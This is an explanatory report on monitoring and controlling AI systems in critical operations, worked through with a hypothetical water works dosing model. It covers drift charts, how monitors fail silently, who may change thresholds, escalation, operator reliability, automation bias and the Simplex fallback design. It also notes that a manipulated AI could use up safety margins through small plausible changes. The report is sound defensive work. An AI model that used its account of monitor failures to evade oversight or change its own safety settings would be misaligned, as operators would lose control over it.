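Suppose 1 dose in 10,000 is faulty, which is about ten a year, and the monitor flags 95 per cent of faulty doses and 1 per cent of good ones. In a year it would flag about ten faulty doses and 1,050 good ones, so fewer than 1 per cent of its alarms would be real. Catching every faulty dose would barely change that share. If the monitor flagged only 1 in 10,000 good doses, about half of its alarms would be real.

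Hospitals have the same problem with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, even though it is much more common than this fault. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* evaluated a model on 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3 per cent of which involved sepsis. The model caught 62 per cent of those cases and correctly raised no alert in 87.6 per cent of the other stays, but it still produced six false alerts for every true one. CISA and ASD's ACSC tell companies to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones, but don't suggest an acceptable ratio. The ratio should depend on the response, since the works can tolerate far more needless switches to the flow rule than needless closures of the outlet.

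### The sepsis alerts of 2020

In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used product, because nurses reported too many of them. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier. Wong, Cao and colleagues later checked the nurses' impression against records from four health systems in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021). Between three weeks before and three weeks after each system's first COVID-19 case, the share of patients setting off an alert each day rose from 9 to 21 per cent. Daily alerts rose by 43 per cent, from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients fell by 35 per cent.

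A control chart could have detected this sooner. In the eight weeks before the week of the first case, the share of patients with alerts averaged 9.0 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. The upper limit would therefore have been about 10.3 per cent, and the share passed it in the week after the first case, at 10.6 per cent. A chart of the number of alerts would have taken two weeks longer, because patient numbers were falling while the remaining patients set off more alerts. Eight weeks is a short baseline and the figures pool 24 hospitals, but the comparison shows that the choice of measure affects how soon a chart detects a change.

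Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the model had become less accurate, and these figures don't establish that it had. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. The researchers point out that even correct alerts might have been unsuitable, since hospitals had designed their response around bacterial sepsis. Michigan could reasonably pause the alerts before establishing whether the model had become less accurate, for the same reason that the water works can switch to the flow rule before anyone has diagnosed version 14.

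Later assessments suggest that the model also had problems unrelated to the pandemic. *From Algorithm to Bedside* cites a test at a large academic hospital in which the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and gave alerts in 18 per cent of all stays. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13 per cent of its alerts in 2023. A drift chart measures change from a baseline, so it would not reveal a problem if the model was already missing most cases when the hospital set that baseline. The works has to test version 14's accuracy before it uses the model's normal performance as a baseline.

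Monitoring methods have improved since 2020. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a study of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, detected harmful shifts in the data without waiting for patient outcomes. Updating the model when the monitor signalled drift improved the model's performance during the pandemic. But *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* found that detection depends heavily on sample size, and that tracking performance alone detects changes in the inputs poorly. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that regulators encourage monitoring without specifying how to detect drift.

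A recent British trial came closer to a working service. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, monitored two chest X-ray products at two National Health Service trusts, using T² to detect unusual images and cumulative sums to track the products' outputs. They set the limits from data and simulation instead of textbook formulas. For each finding, such as a suspected abnormality, they simulated 5,000 runs of a stable product and chose the limit that gave a false alarm in about 5 per cent of runs. That is strict for one chart, but a product with 20 findings, each charted in both directions, would average two false alarms per run.

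The monitor found few changes in the outputs, and most of the unusual images had fixable quality problems. The trial is evidence that hospitals can run such a service, but not that the service prevents harm, because the researchers replayed old X-rays and several of them work for the company that makes the monitor. The results on images and outputs cover only one site because the system kept raw data for only 30 days and the team extracted the second site's data too late.

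The water works learns the result of each dose in five minutes, whereas a hospital may wait days to find out whether a patient had sepsis. The drafting assistant is more like the hospital models, because no instrument measures whether an instruction is right. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes a method that would suit it. Clinicians check a random sample of an AI judge's assessments of other AI systems, and a cumulative sum tracks how often they disagree with the judge. A senior operator could similarly check 20 of the assistant's drafts a week. The night staff's acceptance rate would be a worse measure, because a rise may reflect over-reliance. At one of the British sites, readers accepted the AI's findings more often over the weeks, which Luis and colleagues see as a possible sign of this.

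### When the monitor fails

At 14:14 on 14 August 2003, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, stopped raising alarms and gave no sign that it had failed. Over the next two hours the company lost several high-voltage lines, and the failures spread until 50 million people in eight American states and Canada had no power. According to The Register (2004), the final report on the blackout listed the alarm failure among the direct causes. The operators took more than 90 minutes to begin to suspect that the alarms had failed, according to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004).

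The rest of the system was still collecting valid measurements, so the operators could have checked the grid by hand if they had known they needed to. Instead, they took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. When a neighbouring company called at 15:19 to confirm that a shared line had tripped, FirstEnergy's operator answered that there had been no alarms, so there was no problem.

The computers automatically paged FirstEnergy's IT staff when the main alarm server failed at 14:41 and when its backup failed at 14:54. The staff restarted the main server by 15:08, and its diagnostics showed every process running. But the alarm software was still frozen, and nobody asked the control room whether alarms were coming through. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* lists among the causes FirstEnergy's lack of procedures to keep its operators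 aware of the state of their monitoring tools.

A monitor therefore needs its own check. FirstEnergy's experience shows that this check has to test whether an alarm reaches the operator, because a test of whether the software was running gave the wrong result. The check should run on a different machine, because the stalled software moved to the backup server and brought that down too. Its result has to go to the control room as well as to IT.

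At the water works, the monitor could send the plant controller a signal each time it finishes processing a dose. If the controller receives no signal for ten minutes, it sounds its own alarm and switches dosing to the flow rule, so that version 14 does not keep running unmonitored. A stalled program might keep sending the signal, so the works should also feed the monitor a false reading of 0.3 mg/L once a shift, with the pump and valve disconnected from the test. The operator should confirm that the alarm appears.

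Some of FirstEnergy's paper charts kept scrolling that afternoon with the pens fixed at the last valid value, and there is no sign that anyone noticed. Real chlorine readings fluctuate, so six identical readings in a row should raise an alarm even if the value looks normal. The controller can also fail, as can any device added to monitor it. The final check can be a person who tests the water by hand at the start of every shift.

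### Who may change a threshold

Once a trigger has given a few false alarms, somebody will want to loosen it. Sometimes they will be right, but a company that allows this informally can end up with a monitor that never fires. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, suggests that companies find the organisational side of monitoring harder than the statistics. It counts 30 reports of organisational and skill gaps but only 10 that address them, compared with 9 reports of problems detecting drift and 18 that address them. It also lists the ownership of escalation and action as an open problem.

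At the works, the night operator should not be able to change a threshold. An operator who distrusts version 14 can already switch to the flow rule, and one who thinks an alarm was false can record the reason for the day shift. The process engineer proposes changes, and a named manager who did not propose them approves or rejects them. The vendor may advise but has no access to the settings. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) includes similar controls in a checklist for health data: named responsibility for thresholds, versioned records and advance approval.

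The record of a change might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Control-chart limit L for the prediction error |
| Old and new value | 3.0 to 3.5 |
| Reason | Staff traced most alarms to air bubbles in the analyser |
| Evidence | Replay of the past 12 months: alarms fall from 410 to 96; all four known faults still caught, the slowest 5 minutes later |
| Proposed by, approved by | Process engineer; operations manager |
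| Starts and expires | 1 March; returns to 3.0 on 1 June unless renewed |
| Settings file | Checksums before and after the change |

The evidence row is the most important because it makes the engineer count what the change would miss as well as the alarms it would prevent. In this case, the manager might reasonably refuse the change and ask for the bubbles to be fixed instead. The expiry date guards against temporary exceptions accumulating, a pattern that Carlucci and colleagues described.

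It also helps to decide what action each threshold will trigger before anyone knows the result. *AEGIS*, a system for controlling updates to medical AI, does this for a sepsis model. It rejects an update that catches less than 65 per cent of cases and sends one that catches at least 65 but less than 66 per cent for clinical review. Nobody can then argue after a bad result that 64 per cent is good enough. But the range for review is only one percentage point wide, and chance differences between test sets could easily be larger.

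Thresholds need review even when nobody has complained about them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) recommends weekly or monthly reviews of a monitored system, with extra ones after incidents, sudden changes in performance and system updates. The works should also review its thresholds whenever it adds a water source, since the current dose limits predate its second source.

Software can also change a threshold, since many monitoring tools can recalculate μ and σ from recent data. This saves work and keeps false alarms down, but if version 14 drifted slowly, the recalculated average would drift with it and the cumulative sum would stay near zero. The works should fix the baseline to a period when hand tests confirmed the readings, and require the manager's approval for any recalculation.

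## Escalating to someone who can decide

The plant controller at the water works can start the flow rule by itself, but someone with the authority to do so must decide how long a town should go without water, whether to warn the public and whether to put version 14 back in service. At 3:15 in the morning, the only person on duty may not have that authority.

Staff can carry out "human oversight" when the company writes down a role, a message, a deadline and a default. The role should be a position on a rota, such as duty manager, because a named manager will sometimes be away. The message on the night of the stuck instrument might be: "Chlorine 0.1 mg/L since 3:05, limit 0.5. Flow rule dosing since 3:17. Outlet closes at 3:25 unless you test the tank and find at least 0.5." The deadline is 3:25 because the water leaves the tank at 3:40. The default is what happens if nobody responds by the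 deadline, and here the outlet closes. "Call the next person on the list" is not enough as a default, because the list may run out.

*Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) recommends giving operators a troubleshooting guide for each alarm they must answer. Each guide covers the immediate action, how to decide whether the alarm is real, how to find and fix the cause, and how to bypass the problem. Many companies now put the guide one click away on the operator's screen.

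### A severity scale for the water works

The times below are placeholders, except for the eight minutes at level 3, which run from the message at 3:17 to the closure at 3:25.

| Level | Condition | Who gets the call | Time to respond | What they may decide | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signs of slow drift, water normal | Process engineer | Next working day | Investigate, propose new thresholds | Flow rule takes over at the end of that day |
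| 2 | Unfamiliar inputs or a large disagreement; flow rule already dosing, water normal | Operator on duty | 30 minutes | Keep version 14 off, send for a technician | Flow rule keeps dosing, duty manager gets the call |
| 3 | Three low chlorine readings in a row | Operator on duty, with a copy to the duty manager | 8 minutes | Cancel the outlet closure after a hand test | Outlet closes |
| 4 | Outlet closed, or under-chlorinated water has left the works | Duty manager, then the deputy | 15 minutes each | Bring in other water, warn the public, call the regulator | Operator takes on these powers |

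Like the low-chlorine procedure, the scale starts from symptoms, so nobody has to diagnose version 14 before making a call.

The last cell lets a night operator warn 200,000 people not to drink the water, but only when two managers have failed to answer for half an hour. This will worry some managers, but the alternative is that nobody warns those people. The company can make the operator's job easier by approving the wording in advance, so that the operator only has to fill in the time and the district.

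Anyone on shift may switch control from version 14 to the flow rule, or disconnect the drafting assistant, without asking first, since a needless switch does little harm. This power isn't in the table because it is the same at every level. A manager may ask afterwards why they did it, but the company should not discipline anyone for a stop that turned out to be unnecessary. If operators stop version 14 every week, it may have a problem, or the staff may not trust it enough, and the process engineer can learn from either.

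The software should have no control over escalation. Koelemij (2026) argues in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* that the risk from an AI system comes more from what it has authority to change than from how capable it is. Koelemij says it should never be able to change trip settings, suppress safety functions or bypass independent safeguards. The essay is by a process-control consultant and offers no data, but the rule is easy to follow. The works should extend it to the escalation list, so that neither version 14 nor the assistant can change an alarm's priority or the phone number assigned to it.

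### How much an operator's response is worth

Engineers in hazardous industries put a number on how far they can rely on the person who answers the alarm. In layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA), they estimate how often a fault will get past every safeguard:

harmful events per year = faults per year × P₁ × P₂ × …

where each P is the chance that one safeguard fails when the plant needs it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, HSE, puts the figure for operator action at 1 in 10 typically and 1 in 100 at best.

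Suppose version 14 sets a dangerously low dose ten times a year. If an operator were the only safeguard, the town would get bad water about once a year with typical operator performance, and once in ten years with the best performance. Adding an automatic outlet valve that fails 1 time in 100 would seem to cut the typical figure to 10 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.01 times a year, or once a century.

That multiplication is valid only if the two safeguards are independent, but the operator and the valve both depend on the chlorine analyser. If it sticks at a healthy value, the operator hears no alarm and the valve stays open. The works therefore can't claim a rate close to once a century until it has a second analyser on a separate sample line.

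Bridges and colleagues apply the same test to people. They give no credit for an operator catching their own mistake, since the tiredness or distraction that caused it is probably still there. In other cases, they accept a failure rate of 1 in 10 based on expert judgement alone, provided none of four statements is true. The right-hand column applies these statements to the operator at level 3.

| Statement | At the water works |
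|---|---|
| The operator has less than 15 minutes to detect the problem, diagnose it and act | True: eight minutes |
| The operator has no explicit criteria or instructions | False: the procedure gives both |
| The response involves several people | False: the operator acts alone |
| Nothing tells the operator whether the action worked | False: a new reading follows every dose |

One true statement is enough to require more evidence. The works also fails another of their criteria, that an operator who has to go out into the plant should have more than ten minutes. This criterion applies because the operator has to go to the tank for the hand test.

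The procedure can tolerate this because the outlet closes if the operator does nothing. An operator who fails to cancel 1 in 10 needless closures will sometimes leave the town without water, but that is less harmful than supplying bad water.

The third statement in the table is relevant to who may stop the AI. If a company required the operator to get a manager's approval first, the safeguard would depend on two people responding instead of one, and the company could no longer assume even the 1 in 10. By this measure, requiring approval makes the safeguard less reliable, even though it looks like closer supervision.

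Bridges and colleagues want a company to back its figure with evidence. They also want everyone who might cover a shift, including stand-ins, to be trained, and they want an audit after the first year and every five years after that. Drills are the most direct source of evidence, but it can take many of them. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10 takes 29 drills without a failure, because at a rate of 1 in 10 a run of 28 successes would still happen by luck just over 5 per cent of the time. Showing a rate below 1 in 100 takes 299. A works with six night operators who each drill once a year would need about five years for the first and fifty for the second, so it should not base its plans on the best operator performance in HSE's table.

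Bridges and colleagues favour human response more than many companies do. They say these companies avoid it because people make mistakes, but argue that instruments fail too and that a person can recognise a false alarm and prevent a needless shutdown.

### When the advice comes from an AI

HSE gives one figure for operator action, 1 in 10, regardless of what is on the operator's screen. An operator with an AI's advice may do better or much worse. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Thapa and colleagues list it among the failures that keep people from intervening in time, along with unsafe hand-offs between people and machines.

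Automation bias undermines the independence that LOPA requires between protection layers. Suppose the drafting assistant produces an instruction that lowers the dose, and the operator follows it. When the low reading arrives, the works depends on the same operator to respond, and the operator may well ask the same assistant what to do. If the assistant retrieved a bad page from the manual the first time, it will probably retrieve it again.

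The plant controller should therefore send the level 3 message in fixed wording, and the operator should test the water before reading any draft. The operator can then check the assistant's account against the test kit's figure.

The works can measure its own automation bias by running the same drill with no draft and with a wrong one. The bias is the error rate with the wrong draft minus the error rate with none. If operators make errors in 2 of 20 drills without a draft and 7 of 20 with a wrong draft, the bias is 25 percentage points, and the error rate to assume for an operator given bad advice is about 1 in 3. With only 20 drills of each kind, though, the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 50 points. A third set of drills with correct drafts would measure how much the assistant helps when it is right, and the company needs both figures to decide whether to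 keep it in the control room.

### How many alarms one person can handle

An operator's reliability also depends on how many other alarms are sounding. The process industries have long had numerical limits on this, set out in the American standard ISA-18.2, its international counterpart IEC 62682, and EEMUA 191, a guide from a British-based association of equipment users. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) brings these limits together.

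| Measure, per operator | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in 10 minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1 per cent | Over 2.5 per cent |

An alarm flood is a period with more alarms than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. It lasts until the rate drops below five in ten minutes. These limits assume a large plant with a central control room, and smaller plants may need to adjust them. EEMUA has since issued a fourth edition of its guide, *Alarm Systems* (2024), which a company setting limits now should use.

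Plants have often far exceeded these targets. One alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day, but the Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) gives averages of 1,200 a day in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power. Peaks were 180 to 350 alarms in ten minutes. Those figures are at least fifteen years old, but a company adding AI monitors to an existing control room should first count the alarms its operators already get.

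The target of one alarm in ten minutes comes from how long an alarm takes. IChemE Safety Centre expects an operator to need about ten minutes to assess the situation, correct it and see the process recover. exida's *Evaluating alarm system performance in a multi operator control room* quotes similar reasoning from ISA-18.2. A little queueing theory shows how thin the margin is. If alarms arrive at random, λ per minute, and each takes s minutes, the operator is busy for a fraction ρ = λs of the time, and an alarm waits on average

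wait = ρs / (2(1 − ρ))

before the operator starts on it. With s at five minutes, half of what IChemE Safety Centre expects:

| Alarms in 10 minutes | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 per cent | 2.5 minutes |
| 1.5 | 75 per cent | 7.5 minutes |
| 1.8 | 90 per cent | 22.5 minutes |
| 2 | 100 per cent | Grows without limit |

Going from 1 alarm to 1.8 increases the work by 80 per cent but makes the wait nine times as long. If each alarm took the full ten minutes, an operator at the target rate would have no spare time. The target is better read as a ceiling. One of exida's customers considers it good for an operator to spend 10 per cent of their time on alarms, and normal to spend 40 per cent.

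The formula also assumes that alarms arrive independently, which is least accurate when it matters most. Suppose a dip in the power supply upsets several instruments, and six alarms reach the night operator at once. Five are level 2 alarms with a limit of 30 minutes, and one is the level 3 alarm for low chlorine, with a limit of eight minutes. Each takes five minutes to handle. If the operator works down the screen and the chlorine alarm is at the bottom, they finish it after 30 minutes, which is 22 minutes after the outlet closed. If they start with the shortest deadline, they finish the chlorine alarm after five minutes and the last of the others after 30, meeting every limit.

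The screen should sort alarms by the time left to act and merge alarms that share a cause. The IChemE Safety Centre describes a common fault in which a system raises separate alarms for a cause and its effects and gives them similar priority. On the night the organic matter instrument stuck, version 14's monitors could have raised separate alarms for a stale input, an unfamiliar combination, a disagreement with the flow rule and a large prediction error, all before the third low chlorine reading. The operator needs one message containing all four facts.

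Sorting and merging alarms is not always enough. If all six alarms had eight-minute deadlines, one operator could finish only one in time, and the works would need six operators. No company will pay for that every night, so any alarm with a short deadline must have a default that is safe without human action.

### The San Francisco power cut

When many machines request human confirmation at once, the requests can back up. This happened to Waymo's driverless taxis on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote worker before it goes, and waits for the reply. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, while a spike in requests created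 a backlog.

According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave its Californian regulator, the first signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 pm, the requests began to far exceed their usual volume and the replies slowed. The company suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. The car drove on by itself after over 96 per cent of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the others. The company adds that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

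City officials said a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold that same evening on Waymo's line for emergency services, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Dispatchers called that line 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The county transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), records that at least three cars hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KQED and SFCTA both put the number of stalled cars above 1,500, but Waymo's filing counts 829 cars in the area, so the larger figure probably counts stops rather than cars.

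Waymo introduced the request to a person as a safety measure in its early days and found that it worked in smaller outages. Each request on 20 December may have been sensible. But a company that staffs for ordinary days assumes that the cars will need help at different times, and a power cut is a common-cause event, a single failure that puts all of them in difficulty at once. KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, or one for every 43, and presumably not all 70 were on shift.

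A small shortage of remote workers can create a long queue. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 workers each settle one request a minute while 25 requests arrive. The backlog grows by five a minute. After 55 minutes, the time between the surge and the suspension, 275 cars are waiting and a new request takes nearly 14 minutes to reach a person. In reality the shortage may make itself worse, because a stalled car holds up others. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, and that remote assistance may struggle with this if it treats each car separately.

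The default made it worse, because a car that gets no answer stays where it is. That is cautious for one car on a quiet street, but dozens of stopped cars can block junctions that fire engines need. A default has to be safe when every machine falls back on it at once. Closing the outlet at one water works is safe if the town has stored water, but not if a neighbouring works with the same fault closes its outlet in the same hour and each was the other's backup supply.

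Waymo has since added an alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that the cars send fewer requests. Both ideas also apply to the works. The number of escalations is useful information in itself, so the works could program its alarm system to call the duty manager whenever more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes, whatever they are about.

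A large utility should calculate how long its plants would wait for a decision in its worst common-cause event. Suppose a company runs one dosing model at 43 plants, as many as K-water has, and a faulty update causes an alarm at all of them in the same minute. If a single engineer at headquarters spends ten minutes on each plant, the last one waits seven hours. The same engineer would look more than sufficient on an ordinary day, with one alarm somewhere in the company.

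California has started to require such capacity by law. A 2024 act gave driverless-car companies until 1 July 2026 to staff a line on which emergency services can reach a person within 30 seconds, and the state's motor vehicle department has put the same limit in its rules, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Another act, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), will require enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. Waymo had told the regulator in January that the outage raised no safety or reliability issues for its rulemaking to address.

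### Calling people outside the company

Some level 4 decisions depend on people outside the company. The duty manager needs to know in advance when to call them and what to say.

| Who | When | What to tell them or ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The assistant drafted a dangerous instruction, or a bought-in model misbehaved | Ask whether the model has changed and whether other customers have the fault; ask them to preserve their records |
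| Neighbouring utilities | The outlet is closed, or they may run the same software | Ask for water; tell them the model version and the symptoms |
| Regulator and health authority | Under-chlorinated water may have reached the town | Readings, times, the district affected and what the works has done |

None of these calls should delay a stop. The vendor may know more about the model than anyone at the works, but it can't see the tank, and its support line could jam, as Waymo's did, if one bad update reached all its customers. A contract could state how many customers the vendor can help at once. When a neighbouring company called FirstEnergy in 2003, the operators had no alarms, so they said there was no problem. At the works, a neighbour's report of trouble should put the event at level 2 even if the screens show nothing wrong.

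It would help if each organisation knew beforehand what the others intended to do. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a registry in which infrastructure operators, AI developers, cloud providers and government agencies file "if-then" plans for a common set of scenarios. Each plan would state the threshold, the action and the resources committed to it, and a public authority would look for gaps and conflicts. Mengesha argues that without a registry, the critical conversations will take place for the first time during the crisis. Companies might resist, Mengesha explains, because the benefits are spread widely while each company bears its own costs, and because keeping its plans vague leaves a company more room to bargain with regulators and competitors. The registry is only a proposal, but a water works could get some of the benefit by exchanging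 a one-page plan with its vendor and its two nearest neighbours. The exchange would show, for example, whether two works each planned to borrow the other's water.

Reports to the authorities run to their own clocks, which differ by a factor of tens of thousands.

| Rule | Who must act, and on what | Time allowed | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A company using a high-risk system has reason to think it presents a risk | Without undue delay | Applies to water supply from 2 December 2027 |
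| California SB 53 | A developer of frontier models has a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | In force |
| California's emergency-line rule | A driverless-car company gets a call from emergency services | 30 seconds | In force since July 2026 |
| California SB 1246 | A driverless-car company has a fleetwide failure that may obstruct traffic or emergency services | Immediately | Operative from 1 July 2028 |

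None of the entries already in force covers a waterworks. It will have duties under drinking-water law whatever caused the low chlorine, and a suspected attack may also create duties under cybersecurity law, such as the EU's NIS2 directive. The compliance manager should write each deadline on the level 4 page, with the date it was last checked, because deadlines can change, as the EU's AI deadline already has. The page should also name who files the report. The Californian incident report was one of the four jobs for which Carlucci and colleagues could find no one named to do them.

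A deadline has no effect unless the event counts as an incident. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) drew up eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. The possible outcomes are to escalate the incident, to discard it, or to issue an alert so that others can prepare. The right-hand column applies the criteria to the night at the works, assuming the outlet closed in time.

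| Criterion | Under-dosing by version 14 |
|---|---|
| 1. AI was a causal factor | Yes, if a replay confirms it |
| 2. No exclusion applies, such as military use | None applies |
| 3. Immediate escalation: help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights, loss of developer control | No |
| 4. Shared root cause with earlier incidents | Only if other works had the same failure |
| 5. Harm of at least level 4 on a five-level scale | No |
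| 6. Containment needs international coordination | No |
| 7. Irreversible harm that crosses borders | No |
| 8. Near miss that reveals a failure mode elsewhere | Yes, if others run the same model |

The framework calls for an alert if other works run the model and discards the event if none do. Both outcomes seem right.

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents and classified five as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. The framework worked best for sudden, severe events in which the AI's role was clear. This is a limited test because the team that wrote the criteria also applied them, and none of the incidents involved AI that controlled a plant.

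Their criticism of existing law is more useful to an operating company. Most triggers in the EU AI Act and SB 53 apply only after harm has happened. Some of SB 53's thresholds are as high as 50 people killed or seriously injured, or a billion dollars of damage, while the EU's "serious harm to a person's health" sets no measurable level. A works that closed its outlet at 3:25 might have nothing to report under these definitions, even if the same model was dosing the water in the next valley. EU rules for banks and other financial firms are easier to apply because they use thresholds such as 10 per cent of users or a disruption of more than 24 hours. The works could set a similar threshold and send any event that may affect more than 20,000 of its 200,000 customers straight to level 4.

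Existing rules also tend to apply to incidents one at a time, so a small harm that recurs in many places may never reach a threshold. Gomez and colleagues suggest that authorities watch for an abnormal change in the rate of harm, as banks do with fraud losses. The water works already does something similar when it charts version 14's daily errors. If every works sent its regulator a monthly count of switches to the flow rule, the regulator could run a cumulative sum on the total and might notice a vendor's bad update that no single works had a duty to report.

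## Falling back to conventional or manual control

On the night the organic matter instrument stuck, the plant controller switched dosing from version 14 to the flow rule. The works also had milder options, such as tightening version 14's limits, and harsher ones, such as shutting down. The works should decide in advance which option to use for each fault.

| Level of fallback | At the water works | When it is right |
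|---|---|---|
| 1. Narrow the AI's limits | Raise the lowest permitted dose from 0.8 to 1.4 mg/L while the second source is open | The model works well except in conditions the company can name |
| 2. Reduce the AI to advice | Version 14 proposes each dose and a person approves it | The company doubts the model and has people free to check it |
| 3. Conventional automation | The flow rule sets the dose | Nobody knows what is wrong with the model, but the plant controller and its main instruments work |
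| 4. Manual control | The operator sets a fixed dose and tests the water by hand | The controller or its main instruments may be wrong too |
| 5. Safe shutdown | The works stops supplying water | No other method can keep the water safe |

The works doesn't have to go through the levels in order. At night, reducing version 14 to advice (level 2) would be worse than replacing it, because the operator would have to approve 12 doses an hour. At a minute each, that would take a fifth of the shift, and after a hundred sensible proposals the operator would probably stop checking. Level 2 suits slower decisions, such as when to service a pump.

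Narrower limits would have been enough that night. The water used up 0.8 mg/L of chlorine, so a dose of 1.4 mg/L would have left 0.6 mg/L. But a controller that only refuses a low dose leaves the water with no new dose, so it also needs a substitute, such as the lowest permitted dose. Limits are less effective against sabotage. Koelemij warns that a manipulated AI could make a series of small changes that are each plausible but together use up the plant's safety margin.

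Shutting down the water supply cuts off homes and the fire brigade and can also make the water less safe, so it is not always the most cautious choice. When pressure in the mains drops, dirty groundwater can seep in through leaks, so a shutdown meant to protect people from under-treated water could contaminate the pipes.

Closing the outlet for an hour is much less drastic if the town has stored water. Suppose its reservoirs hold 6,600 cubic metres. They would last six hours at night, when the town uses 1,100 cubic metres an hour, but only three in the morning, when it uses twice as much. The procedure should give both figures so that the operator knows how long the outlet can stay closed.

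### The Simplex design

Level 3 needs a rule for when to take control away from the AI. Control engineers have worked on this for more than two decades, and their best-known answer is the Simplex architecture. It pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers have shown to be safe. A decision module chooses which controller runs the plant.

Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the idea with two programs that sort a list. Engineers can prove that the slow program is correct, but not the fast one. They let the fast program only rearrange the items, not add, delete or change any, and then quickly check that the list is in order. If the fast program is late or gets the order wrong, the slow one sorts the list. The final list is therefore correct whatever mistakes the fast program makes.

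A chlorine dose is harder to check because the right dose depends on the water. For cases like this, Sha would check what a command could do to the plant and allow it if the simple controller could still recover afterwards, even though nobody knows whether the command is the best one.

Yang, Islam and colleagues define this condition exactly in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*. They call a state of the plant recoverable if the simple controller could take over from there and keep the plant safe from then on. Only some safe states are recoverable. For example, a car heading towards a wall at 50 km/h from one metre away hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

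At regular intervals, Δt apart, the decision module does the following:

1. It reads the state of the plant, x, and the command the complex controller has given, u.
2. It calculates every state the plant could reach under that command before the next check.
3. It checks that none of these states is unsafe.
4. It checks that every state the plant could be in at the next check is recoverable.
5. If both checks pass, the complex controller keeps control. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.

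In symbols, the complex controller keeps control only if

Reach≤Δt(x, u) ∩ U = ∅ and Reach=Δt(x, u) ⊆ R

where U is the set of unsafe states and R the set of recoverable ones. The first Reach is every state possible up to the next check, and the second is every state possible at that check.

This provably works because the plant starts in a recoverable state, and each time both checks pass, it will still be in one at the next check. The first time either check fails, the plant is therefore still recoverable, so the simple controller can take over and keep it safe.

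The design suits AI because the proof requires a sound model of the plant but not of the complex controller, which could be a neural network or a person. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting a learned controller's authority without having to verify the controller itself.

### Why the edge of the safe region is too late

One of Yang and colleagues' case studies is a water tank. The level rises by 1 unit per unit of time while the pump runs, and by another unit as the pump shuts down. Suppose the tank overflows at a level of 10. The decision module then has to switch off the pump by the time the level reaches 9, which is the edge of the recoverable region.

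Even 9 is too late if the module checks only at intervals. With half a unit of time between checks, the level could be just under 9 at one check and almost 9.5 at the next. The module therefore has to act at 8.5:

switching level = limit − overshoot − fastest rise × time between checks = 10 − 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 8.5

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common technique, which is to base the margin on how fast the plant can change and the time between checks. The overshoot depends on the machine. For the rover in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), it is the braking distance, which must be shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle.

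At the water works, the decision module can check a dose before the pump delivers it:

requested dose − most chlorine the water could use up ≥ 0.5 mg/L

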